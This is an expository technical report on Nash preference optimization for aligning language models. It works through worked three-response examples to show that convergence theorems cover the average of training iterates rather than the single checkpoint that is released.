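# Which Policy the Guarantees of Nash Preference Optimization Cover

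## What does Nash preference optimization promise?

Nash preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on pairwise comparisons, in which a human or machine rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The methods treat training as a game between two language models, each scored by the share of comparisons it wins. They aim for the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither model can win a larger share by changing its strategy alone. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) set out the approach for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and much of the later literature uses their name for it, NLHF.

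The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Because scores always form a ranking, they cannot reproduce the choices of raters who, as a group, prefer b to a, c to b and a to c. Nash methods exist largely to deal with such cycles.

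The equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time against any competitor. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) call this property robust alignment in *COMAL*. The guarantee covers only that policy, but a training run produces one policy after every round, as well as their average. A developer picks one policy for release, and many of the theorems are about a policy that nobody releases.

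### The game

A policy assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. A language model with fixed sampling settings is a policy. It assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

A preference model is a function P(y beats y' | x), the probability that response y wins the comparison with response y' on prompt x. Munos and colleagues read it as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y. The theory asks only one thing of it, that the two directions of a comparison add up to one:

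P(y beats y' | x) + P(y' beats y | x) = 1.

It follows that a response scores exactly 1/2 against itself. Nothing requires the probabilities to come from scores.

The win rate of a policy π against a policy π', written P(π beats π'), is the average of P(y beats y' | x) when prompts come from a fixed distribution, y comes from π and y' comes from π'. In the game, the first player chooses π and receives this number; the second chooses π' and receives one minus it. Munos and colleagues then look for the policy that solves

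max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π').

The inner minimum is π's lowest win rate against any rival. The outer maximum picks the policy for which this win rate is highest.

### Where the 50% comes from

No policy can have a worst-case win rate above 50%, because its rival could be an exact copy, against which it would score 50%. Showing that some policy reaches 50% is harder, and the proof relies mostly on the symmetry of the game.

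Call the best achievable worst-case win rate v. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that in a game of this kind, with randomization allowed, the order of the two choices makes no difference:

v = max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π beats π').

Replacing P(π beats π') on the far right with 1 − P(π' beats π) gives 1 − (max over π' of min over π of P(π' beats π)). The part in parentheses is the original problem with the two players' names exchanged, so its value is also v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

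A policy that attains this value is a Nash policy. The concept is older than language models. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) take it from social choice theory, where it is called the minimax winner or von Neumann winner. Voting theorists also call it a maximal lottery.

Nash preference optimization promises a policy that is preferred to any competing policy. Munos and colleagues formally count one policy as preferred to another if its win rate, averaged over samples, is at least 1/2, so a tie is enough. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the policy "consistently generates responses preferred over those generated by any competing policy". *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) words the promise better, describing a policy that wins "on average" against any opponent.

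In the COMAL paper, Liu and colleagues limit "any opponent" to policies whose responses have positive probability under the starting model. These opponents can tailor their answers to each prompt separately, so a policy that can do the same has a worst-case win rate of 50% overall only if it has one of 50% on every prompt that has positive probability. The examples below can thus consider one prompt at a time and leave it unstated.

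The guarantee is relative to P, and in practice P is usually another trained network. The COMAL experiments used Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, an eight-billion-parameter judge, both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. A policy that no rival beats according to such a judge may still lose when people compare the responses. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) study this problem in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, for equilibria computed from an imperfect judge. Their bound on the shortfall under the true preferences grows with the product of the judge's error and a term that is large when the starting model rarely produces some of the responses. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this product by more than a constant factor.

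### A game with three responses

The COMAL paper contains a small synthetic game that is convenient for checking claims. The game has one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. Response b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time.

A model that always answers a wins only 10% of comparisons against a rival that always answers b. A model that always answers b likewise wins only 10% against c. Always answering c has the best worst-case win rate of the three, at 20% against a. A reward model would probably also favor c, because the standard (Bradley-Terry) fit ranks responses by total wins when each pair is compared equally often, and c has the most. Maximizing that reward gives a policy that loses 80% of comparisons to a.

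To find the Nash policy, let p, q and r be the probabilities of a, b and c. Against any one response, the policy's win rate is 50% plus the sum of its gains and losses relative to a tie. In this game the Nash policy turns out to give all three responses positive probability and to tie with each of them, which yields three equations:

- against a: 0.4q − 0.3r = 0
- against b: 0.4r − 0.4p = 0
- against c: 0.3p − 0.4q = 0

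The second gives p = r and the third gives q = 3p/4. Since the probabilities add up to one, the solution is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly 36%, 27% and 36%. This policy scores (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/11 = 5.5/11 against a, (4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9)/11 = 5.5/11 against b, and (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5)/11 = 5.5/11 against c, which is exactly 50% each time. Its score against a rival that mixes these answers is an average of the three, so that is 50% too.

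In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Response b gets the least because the contest between a and c is the closest, at 80 to 20.

The numbers are more extreme than a population of consistent people could produce. Someone who ranks the three responses from best to worst can agree with at most two of the three links in the cycle, so in any group of such people the three percentages add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 260. A judge could produce these percentages only if its own choices were cyclic. This is possible for a neural network, but it makes the game a stress test and not a realistic model of public opinion. With consistent rankers, the weakest link is at most two thirds, so some fixed answer wins at least one third of the time even against the response that beats it most often.

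### Why the policy may have to randomize

The three fixed answers fail for a general reason. If always answering y is a Nash policy, then y must win at least half its comparisons with every other response, and more than half if there are no exact ties. A response that wins more than half its comparisons with every other response is a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a deterministic Nash policy exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that this policy is then the only Nash policy.

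So a cycle alone does not make the Nash policy randomize. In their counterexample, three responses beat each other in a circle by narrow margins, and a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The Nash policy always gives the fourth.

Preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is rational. If a third of the raters rank the responses y1, y2, y3, a third y2, y3, y1 and a third y3, y1, y2, then each response loses to another by two to one. It is less clear how often real prompts lack a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues assume that raters draw their rankings at random and that no response is more than a bounded factor more attractive than another. They show that, with at least three raters, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists then tends to zero as the number of responses grows. Their model seems to fit open questions with many nearly equal answers, but not questions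 with a single right answer.

Munos and colleagues also argue for mixing because it is more stable. In their example, three types of rater produce a cycle of preferences among three responses. When the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy chooses the responses with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximizes a fitted reward always chooses the first response, but switches entirely to the second once the first type becomes slightly more common than the other two. The same change in the population shifts the Nash probabilities only slightly.

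In game theory, a strategy that randomizes is called a mixed strategy, which here means a probability distribution over responses. A language model already defines such a distribution, so it needs no extra device to randomize. If a, b and c start with different tokens, a single model can play the Nash policy of the three-response game by giving those first tokens probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 and then continuing each response with certainty. The theory allows such a model, but whether training produces one is a separate question.

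### Measuring the shortfall

Two numbers measure how far a policy falls short of the promise. Its exploitability is 50% minus its worst-case win rate. Its duality gap is the highest win rate any rival achieves against it, minus the policy's worst-case win rate. A rival wins whenever the policy loses, so the best rival's win rate is 100% minus the policy's worst-case win rate. The duality gap is therefore exactly twice the exploitability.

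Both are easy to compute when there are few responses. A rival's win rate is an average over the responses it gives, so no mixture can do better than its single best response, and we only need to test the policy against each response in turn. Hosseini and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. Their Best-of-Nash method, which relies on a related fact, samples candidate responses and solves a linear program for the distribution whose lowest win rate against any candidate is as high as possible.

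For the three-response game the numbers are as follows. The fifth row is the point from which the COMAL experiments start their training runs.

| Probabilities of a, b, c | Against a | Against b | Against c | Worst case | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 40 points | 80 points |
| 0, 1, 0 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 40 points | 80 points |
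| 0, 0, 1 | 20% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 60 points |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 53.3% | 50% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 3.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 61% | 54% | 36% | 36% | 14 points | 28 points |
| 4/11, 3/11, 4/11 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

An even split is already close to the Nash policy here, while any policy that always gives the same answer is far from it. A high win rate against one opponent is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit, since always answering b wins 90% of the time against a but ties for the worst exploitability in the table.

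Some papers define "duality gap" for a different game. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty in the payoffs for departing from the starting model, so a gap of zero identifies the equilibrium of the penalized game. In this report, exploitability and duality gap refer to the game without the penalty unless otherwise noted.

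### Five policies

Training proceeds in rounds, and the policy after each round is an iterate. A checkpoint is the saved model that implements an iterate. A paper or product announcement may refer to any of five policies, which are easy to confuse.

- The Nash policy is the solution of the game, with a worst-case win rate of 50%. It is defined by P alone and need not coincide with anything that training produces.
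- The mixture policy is the average of the iterates: choose one of them uniformly at random, then sample the whole response from it. Classical guarantees for multiplicative weights, an update that shifts probability towards winning responses, concern this policy. The theoretical algorithm of Swamy and colleagues returns it.
- The last iterate is the policy after the final round. It can differ sharply from the mixture. If eleven rounds happened to produce "always a" four times, "always b" three times and "always c" four times, the mixture would be the Nash policy, and the last iterate would have a worst case of 10% or 20%.
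- The best checkpoint is the one that scores highest on validation data. The practical algorithm of Swamy and colleagues returns this policy instead of the mixture. The yardstick varies: the experiments in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) first select two checkpoints per method by their win rate against the starting model, whereas those in the COMAL paper select by validation loss. Neither is a worst-case win rate.
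- The served policy is the distribution that users actually draw from, a checkpoint together with its decoding settings. Suppose again that a, b and c start with different tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, then turns even a perfect Nash policy into one that always answers a or always answers c, depending on how the software breaks the tie, and the worst-case win rate falls from 50% to 10% or 20%.

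## Which policy do the original theorems name?

Three papers from 2024 describe self-play methods that aim at the Nash policy itself, without a penalty for leaving the starting model. Swamy and colleagues named their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Wu, Sun and colleagues independently developed a method with the same full name, shortened to SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues proposed a third, DNO, in *Direct Nash Optimization*. The convergence argument is essentially the same in all three and concerns the mixture policy, but the practical versions end with a single checkpoint.

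### The update behind all three

The methods share multiplicative weights (also known as Hedge), the update that shifts probability towards winning responses. If π_t is the policy in round t, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y beats π_t)) / Z_t.

Here P(y beats π_t) is the probability that response y wins against a response drawn from π_t. The step size η controls how strongly this probability affects the policy update, and Z_t makes the new probabilities add up to one.

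The policy serves as its own opponent, hence "self-play". The textbook method trains two players against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of the same algorithm, started identically, would make the same move in every round.

Rosset and colleagues divide the win rate by η, so their η is the inverse of the step size used here.

An exact update needs the win rate of every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. SPPO samples responses and fits the change in each one's log-probability to η × (win rate − 1/2). DNO fits differences between pairs of responses, so Z_t cancels. SPO uses the win rate as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The theorems on the mixture assume that the resulting policy matches the formula exactly.

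### Why the average converges

The proof compares the training run with an arbitrary fixed policy π. It tracks the KL divergence KL(π‖π_t), the average of log(π(y)/π_t(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π_t rarely gives responses that are common under π.

Taking logarithms in the update rule and averaging over π's responses gives

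KL(π‖π_t) − KL(π‖π_{t+1}) = η × P(π beats π_t) − log Z_t.

The left side is the distance by which the update moves the policy towards the rival.

Next, we need an upper limit on log Z_t. By definition, Z_t is the average of exp(η × P(y beats π_t)) over responses drawn from π_t. These win rates lie between 0 and 1, and their average is exactly 1/2, because it is the win rate of π_t against itself. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives

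log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.

Substituting this into the equation above gives, for every round,

η × (P(π beats π_t) − 1/2) ≤ KL(π‖π_t) − KL(π‖π_{t+1}) + η²/8.

When we add up rounds 1 to T, each intermediate divergence appears once with a plus and once with a minus sign. Only KL(π‖π₁) − KL(π‖π_{T+1}) remains, and this is at most KL(π‖π₁), since a divergence is never negative. Dividing by ηT gives

average over t of P(π beats π_t) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π‖π₁)/(ηT) + η/8.

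By the definition of the mixture, the average on the left is the rival's win rate against it. The right side is smallest when η = √(8 KL(π‖π₁)/T), which yields the theorem:

P(π beats the mixture) − 1/2 ≤ √(KL(π‖π₁)/(2T)).

This argument does not limit any single term of the sum. A rival can beat π_T by a wide margin if it did badly enough against earlier iterates, so the bound does not carry over to the last iterate.

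In practice, one step size has to work against every rival. Let K be the largest possible value of KL(π‖π₁). A rival attains it by always giving the response with the lowest probability under the starting model, so K is minus the logarithm of that probability. With η = √(8K/T), the mixture's exploitability is at most √(K/(2T)), and its duality gap is at most twice that.

### How many rounds the bound needs

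For three responses and a uniform start, K is log 3, or about 1.10. After three rounds, the bound on exploitability is √(1.10/6), or about 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees a worst-case win rate of only about 7% (0.5 − 0.43). In the three-response game, even the policy that always answers *a* has a worst-case win rate of 10%.

The actual policies are much better than that. Exact updates in the three-response game, using the theorem's step size of 1.71, give the following results.

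| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Win rate against the previous policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (uniform start) | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | – | 3.3 points |
| π₂ | 31.5%, 33.3%, 35.3% | 50.1% | 3.9 points |
| π₃ | 30.0%, 32.4%, 37.6% | 50.1% | 4.0 points |
| Mixture of π₁, π₂ and π₃ | 31.6%, 33.0%, 35.4% | – | 3.7 points |

The mixture's exploitability is well below the 43-point limit but slightly above that of the policy training started from. It is low because the starting policy happens to be close to the Nash policy in this game. The theorem guarantees a limit of 5 points only after 220 rounds when training starts from a uniform policy over three responses.

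Language models are much harder to cover, because K depends on the least likely response. If the starting model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of about 37%, the whole response has a probability of e^−200, although no single token is surprising. Against a rival that always gives this response, the bound after three rounds is 5.8, more than ten times the largest possible exploitability. The bound takes over 400 rounds to exclude anything and 40,000 to reach 0.05.

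The bound is more useful against rivals that resemble the starting model. If a rival never gives any response more than twice the starting model's probability, its divergence from that model is at most log 2. With a step size chosen for such rivals, the bound is 0.34 after three rounds and falls to 0.05 after 139, which is still far more rounds than language model experiments usually run. Restricting the rivals this way also narrows "any competing policy" to policies close to the starting model.

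These figures are upper limits, so a mixture of three iterates may do much better, as it does in the table, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

### What the papers prove

The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues is more general than the proof above. It applies to any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight tends to zero. If such an algorithm plays against itself, the average of its iterates approaches the Nash policy at the same rate as that shortfall approaches zero.

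For their own algorithm, they derive a bound of 8H√(log n/T), where n is the number of actions available at each step and H is the number of steps. Their payoffs run from −1 to 1 and their error adds both players' possible gains, so their error is four times the exploitability as measured here. Dividing by four gives a bound of 2H√(log n/T). With one step and three actions, this bound is 1.21 after three rounds and first falls below 0.5 after 18. It depends on T in the same way as the bound proved above, but its constant is larger.

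They also prove a faster rate, of order 1/T up to logarithmic factors, for games in which one policy beats every other by more than a certain margin and contests among the rest stay within that margin. This result is also about the average. For the last iterate, a footnote recommends a different algorithm, optimistic mirror descent.

The theorem for SPPO bounds the duality gap of the mixture at order 1/√T, with a step size of the same order. Wu and colleagues assume that the network can reproduce the exact update. Their proof takes a regret bound that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1999 and sets the opponent equal to the current policy, which again brings in the 50% tie. The bound depends on the starting model through the quantity K above, the largest absolute log-probability that model assigns to any response. Wu and colleagues call K "a (large) constant" and omit it from the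 notation O(1/√T), although K accounts for the difference between 220 rounds and 40,000.

DNO's numbered theorem limits how far the learned policy can be, in a single round, from the policy that the exact update would produce. It measures this in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of responses). The squared distance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, provided that those examples cover the responses on which the two policies disagree. The theorem does not limit the exploitability of any policy.

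For convergence of the mixture, Rosset and colleagues refer to the SPO proof, which covers the case where every update is exact. They "expect" the errors of inexact updates simply to add to that guarantee. This seems to need more work, because an inexact update adds a term to the sum in the proof above, the average over the rival's responses of log(exact probability/learned probability). This term can be large even when the exact and learned policies are close in total variation, since the learned policy may give a rare response a far smaller probability than the exact one does, and a rival can give that response every time. A guarantee for the mixture of learned policies would therefore need some control over rare responses too.

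They also have a result about individual iterates, which comes closer to what a developer wants to know: each exact update is at least as good as its predecessor in a direct comparison. The reason is simple. The new policy is the one that maximizes

P(π beats π_t) − KL(π‖π_t)/η,

and π_t itself scores 1/2 on this measure. The new policy must score at least as much, so its win rate against π_t is at least 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)/η.

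This result guarantees only that each update beats the previous policy. Both updates in the table above do so, but exploitability rises each time. With cyclic preferences, each policy in a sequence can beat its predecessor without the sequence getting any closer to the Nash policy. For example, "always b" beats "always a", "always c" beats "always b", and "always a" beats "always c".

The averaging argument still works when each player incurs a KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy. The game remains symmetric, so every policy still scores 1/2 against itself, and the penalty is convex, so the mixture's penalty is no greater than the average penalty of its iterates. A no-regret algorithm's average therefore approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, which generally differs from the Nash policy. The average-iterate theorem for Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO),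 a method by Zhang and colleagues, is a result of this kind for the mixture. INPO also has a separate last-iterate result.

### What the algorithms return

SPO returns the mixture in theory and the best checkpoint on validation data in practice. The practical version rewards each new trajectory (a complete sequence of actions, such as a whole response) by its win rate against a queue of typically 10 to 100 recent ones. Swamy and colleagues tested it on small discrete problems and simulated robots, not on language models. With three options and cyclic preferences, it came very close to the Nash policy. In a robot task with cyclic preferences over directions, the agent swept out full circles as training went on. Its average behavior over the run matched the equilibrium, as the theorem would suggest, but a checkpoint contains the policy from only one point in the run.

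Better validation would not close this gap. In the earlier example of eleven rounds, whose mixture is the Nash policy, a developer who could measure worst-case win rates perfectly would still have to choose "always c", which has a worst-case win rate of 20%.

The SPPO algorithm is a loop with no return statement, so readers must infer from the experiments which policy Wu and colleagues had in mind. They ran three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and, in a second run, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report scores for all three checkpoints, and the headline results come from the third.

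The mixture for T = 3 does not include the third trained checkpoint. The starting model counts as π₁, so the three trained checkpoints are π₂, π₃ and π₄, and the theorem with T = 3 covers a mixture of π₁, π₂ and π₃. The third trained checkpoint joins only at T = 4, and a developer who served that mixture would answer a quarter of all requests with the starting model.

The step size does not match the theorem either. For K = 200 and three rounds, the proof above gives a step size of about 23, but the experiments used 1,000. With η = 1,000, the term η/8 alone is 125, so the bound is vacuous for any number of rounds. In the three-response game, a single exact update of this size would turn the uniform policy into one that almost always answers c. The trained networks presumably changed much less than the formula prescribes, in which case they did not carry out the exact update that the theorem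 assumes.

Rosset and colleagues' theoretical algorithm returns the mixture, which they acknowledge is "unrealistic to deploy". The practical version, DNO-Prct, returns whichever of the policies π₁ to π_{T+1} scores best on validation data. In each round it samples several responses per prompt, has an annotator rank them together with a response from a stronger teacher model, and keeps only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It then trains on those pairs with the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The case for releasing one checkpoint rests on the result that each exact update beats its predecessor, and on being able to pick the best iterate afterwards.

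Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented DNO-Prct and trained for three rounds; they report that the largest original run used six. They state that the practical procedure "does not inherit these guarantees", and list finite samples, ratings by a language model, the filtering of pairs, the reuse of older pairs and the selection of a single checkpoint as departures from the theory. More data or a better annotator could reduce some of these errors. Selecting a checkpoint is different because, even after a perfect run of the exact algorithm, the theorem would apply to the mixture and the developer would have only one of its components.

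In the table below, the rates refer to exploitability and assume exact updates.

| Method | Policy in the convergence theorem | Policy returned or reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, Swamy and colleagues | Mixture of π₁ to π_T | In theory the mixture; in practice the best iterate on validation data | 2H√(log n/T); order 1/T, up to logarithms, with a clear winner |
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | Mixture of π₁ to π_T | No return statement; headline results from the checkpoint after round three | Order 1/√T |
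| DNO, Rosset and colleagues | Mixture of π₁ to π_T, by reference to the SPO proof | In theory the mixture; in practice the best of π₁ to π_{T+1} on validation data | Order 1/√T, from the SPO proof |

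## What is lost when the last iterate replaces the average?

The theorems behind SPO, SPPO and DNO bound the exploitability of the mixture, but they don't show that the last iterate approaches the Nash policy. Under exact multiplicative weights, the last iterate does not approach the Nash policy if that policy gives every response positive probability. Each update then increases the KL divergence from the Nash policy, or leaves it unchanged if training has already reached a Nash policy.

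### Why exact updates move away

Let π* be a Nash policy that gives every response positive probability. The proof starts from the same equation as the averaging theorem, with π* as the rival:

KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = η × P(π* beats π_t) − log Z_t.

The win rate on the right is always 1/2. No response wins more than half its comparisons with π*, and the average of these win rates over π*'s own responses is 1/2, because it is π*'s win rate against itself. Every response has positive weight in this average, so if any response had a win rate below 1/2, the average would be below 1/2 too. Each response therefore ties with π*, and so does any policy that mixes them.

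Substituting 1/2 and the definition of Z_t gives

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log E exp(η × (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)),

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π_t. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average of the exponent is zero, since π_t also ties with itself. The expectation is therefore at least 1 and its logarithm at least 0. It equals 0 only if every response ties with π_t, which makes π_t a Nash policy.

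*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) applies this idea to two separate players. The usual proof gives an upper bound on the change in KL divergence, and Bailey and Piliouras show that this change is never negative.

In the three-response game, a single update can move the policy further from the Nash policy. Suppose training starts from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for a, b and c, with η = 1. Against this policy, a wins 39% of the time, b 46% and c 64%. The update multiplies the three probabilities by exp(−0.11), exp(−0.04) and exp(0.14), which gives 0.179, 0.480 and 0.345. Dividing by their sum, 1.0046, gives a new policy of about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). The KL divergence from the Nash policy rises by log 1.0046, from 0.122 to 0.127.

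The worst-case win rate improves slightly in the same step, from 36.0% to 36.2%. KL divergence and exploitability measure different things, so a policy can improve slightly on one while getting worse on the other. The effect on training only becomes clear over more rounds.

### One lap around the Nash policy

Continuing the same run with exact updates gives the following policies.

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | KL divergence from the Nash policy | Exploitability |
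|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 20.0%, 50.0%, 30.0% | 0.122 | 14.0 points |
| π₇ | 15.2%, 26.2%, 58.6% | 0.154 | 7.1 points |
| π₁₀ | 20.0%, 15.1%, 65.0% | 0.169 | 13.5 points |
| π₂₀ | 63.9%, 8.2%, 27.9% | 0.220 | 14.4 points |
| π₃₀ | 39.9%, 50.7%, 9.4% | 0.290 | 12.2 points |
| π₃₅ | 13.7%, 66.6%, 19.7% | 0.333 | 22.5 points |
| Mixture of π₁ to π₃₅ | 37.6%, 28.3%, 34.2% | 0.001 | 1.4 points |

The policy first favors b, then c, which beats b, then a, which beats c, and then b again. After about 35 rounds it has circled the Nash policy once and is farther from it than when it started. Exploitability rises and falls during the circuit, but overall it increases from 14.0 to 22.5 points.

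The mixture of the same 35 policies has an exploitability of only 1.4 points. For this starting policy, step size and number of rounds, the averaging theorem guarantees that the mixture's exploitability is at most (log 5)/35 + 1/8, or 17.1 points. The last iterate's exploitability exceeds that limit, so the theorem would be false if it were stated for the last iterate.

The reason the mixture does so well is easy to see in this game. An update changes log(π_t(a)/π_t(c)) by η times the difference between the win rates of a and c, which works out as η × (0.3 − 1.1π_t(b)). Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

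average probability of b = 3/11 − (total change in log(π(a)/π(c)))/(1.1ηT).

When the ratio of a to c returns close to its starting value after a lap, the last term is small and b's average probability is close to its Nash probability of 3/11. The same argument works for the other two responses. The mixture is accurate because the iterates circle the Nash policy, even if none of them comes close to it.

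### Cycling in zero-sum games generally

Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but the policy still never gets closer to the Nash policy than it was at the start. By the Hoeffding bound used earlier, the KL divergence rises by at most η²/8 per round, so with the step size recommended for the averaging theorem, η = √(8K/T), it rises by at most K over T rounds.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the KL divergence stays constant. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study this limit for a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights and a version of gradient ascent. They prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium with full support, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different rules within the family.

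"Almost every" refers to pairs of starting strategies, so it could technically exclude the identical pairs that self-play uses. In the three-response game, we can check self-play directly. The policies at a given KL divergence from the Nash policy form a closed loop around it, and the continuous-time policy travels around this loop forever.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, regret, and with it the error of the average, falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than the worst-case rate of 1/√t for discrete rounds. The faster rate is for the average, so it is not evidence that the last iterate converges.

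The results also cover equilibria without full support, which matters for language models because a Nash policy is unlikely to use every possible string of text. In that case, the probability of responses that no equilibrium uses gradually falls to zero, and the learning process keeps cycling among the rest. It can converge only if the game has only one equilibrium and it is deterministic.

With a fixed step size, the outcome is worse than a loop. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proves that the players' strategies approach the boundary, where at least one option has probability zero. If the KL divergence stayed below some limit, the policy would remain in a region that excludes both the boundary and the equilibrium. Each update there raises the divergence by at least a fixed amount, so the divergence would eventually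 pass the limit, a contradiction. Cheung assumes a step size of at most 1/4, but in the self-play case the proof above works for any step size.

A last iterate near the boundary cannot approximate the Nash policy well. In the three-response game, a policy that never gives one of the responses has a worst-case win rate of at most 39.1%, however well it balances the other two. In the long run, therefore, the exploitability of the iterates never falls much below 10.9 points.

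Cheung also shows that the strategies need not settle at the boundary. If the equilibrium is unique and has full support, and the step size is small enough, at least two of the players' probabilities fall below any given level and recover above a fixed one infinitely often. A kind of answer could then be almost absent from one checkpoint and common in a later one, with no change in the raters' preferences.

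Bailey and Piliouras extend the divergence result to players with different or decreasing step sizes, to related learning rules and to networks of more than two players. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) makes a similar claim for almost all zero-sum games, although its main theorem on the subject does not apply to classical rock-paper-scissors, the simplest game related to the three-response game. Game theorists now treat the gap between the average and last iterates as standard. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), Cai, Luo and colleagues list language model alignment among the uses of self-play and point out that the last iterate is the strategy the players actually use.

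### Two demonstrations

Liu and colleagues built the three-response game to test whether alignment methods behave this way. They started every method from the same point as the run above and used a step size of 0.3. With exact win rates, multiplicative weights moved away from the Nash policy. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all cycled in runs that used only sampled comparisons, with enough in each round to keep the noise small.

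The three methods cycle for somewhat different reasons. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) is a variant of DPO that does not assume preferences come from scores. Fully minimizing its loss is equivalent to taking one multiplicative weights step, so repeated IPO follows the path described above, apart from sampling error. Near the Nash policy, a linear approximation of the update gives a cycle of about 100 rounds at this step size, with the KL divergence growing by roughly half each cycle.

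SPPO differs slightly from multiplicative weights because it replaces log Z_t with η/2. The true log Z_t exceeds η/2 by exactly the rise in KL divergence from the proof. This difference is about 0.0004 in the first round of this experiment, which explains why Liu and colleagues found that SPPO behaved almost identically to multiplicative weights.

The proof does not cover iterative DPO, which is a different algorithm. Its policy swung between extremes, such as almost always giving response *a*. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round of DPO ends in a nearly deterministic policy. New comparisons then favor a different response, and the next round moves to that one.

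The game itself does not force a method to cycle, since COMAL, the algorithm proposed in the same paper, reached the Nash policy from the same starting point. INPO also converged, but to the equilibrium of a penalized game. The experiment involves only three probabilities and nearly noise-free data, which makes it good evidence about the algorithms. But it is not evidence that a language model cycles in practice, where training runs are short and the cycles in the judge's preferences may be much weaker.

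In the second demonstration, which Swamy and colleagues used to test SPO, a neural network controlled a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface (the Ant-v3 environment). The preference between runs depended on where the robot ended up. A run lost to runs that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, as seen from the center, and this rule made up 70% of the preference. The other 30% favored runs that ended further from the center, up to a distance of 10.

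No direction is best under this rule, because a direction slightly ahead of it always beats it. Swamy and colleagues could not compute the equilibrium exactly, but they argue from symmetry that it should spread the endpoints evenly over all directions, away from the center.

The paper plots the robot's final position every 100,000 training steps. The positions move repeatedly around a circle with a radius of about 10. Together they cover the circle evenly, as the equilibrium would. The paper shows four of the ten runs and reports the same pattern in all of them.

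If the robot ended every run from a single checkpoint near the same angle, a rival that aimed slightly ahead of it would win the angle comparison almost every time. The plots do not show how widely one checkpoint's endpoints vary, so some randomization within a checkpoint remains possible. But the repeated circling suggests that most of the variety comes from changes between checkpoints. The robot was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than exact multiplicative weights, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the exact update.

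The same caution applies to SPO's success in the game with three options. Swamy and colleagues measured it using the average choice over all 50 million steps, so the result doesn't show how the policy at step 50 million performs.

### Fixed rivals and worst-case rivals

Some of the theorem's guarantee carries over to a single checkpoint if the developer picks the one to release uniformly at random from the T checkpoints. A rival chosen before the draw has the same expected win rate against the released checkpoint as against the mixture. If the mixture's exploitability is 2 percentage points, that expected win rate is at most 52%.

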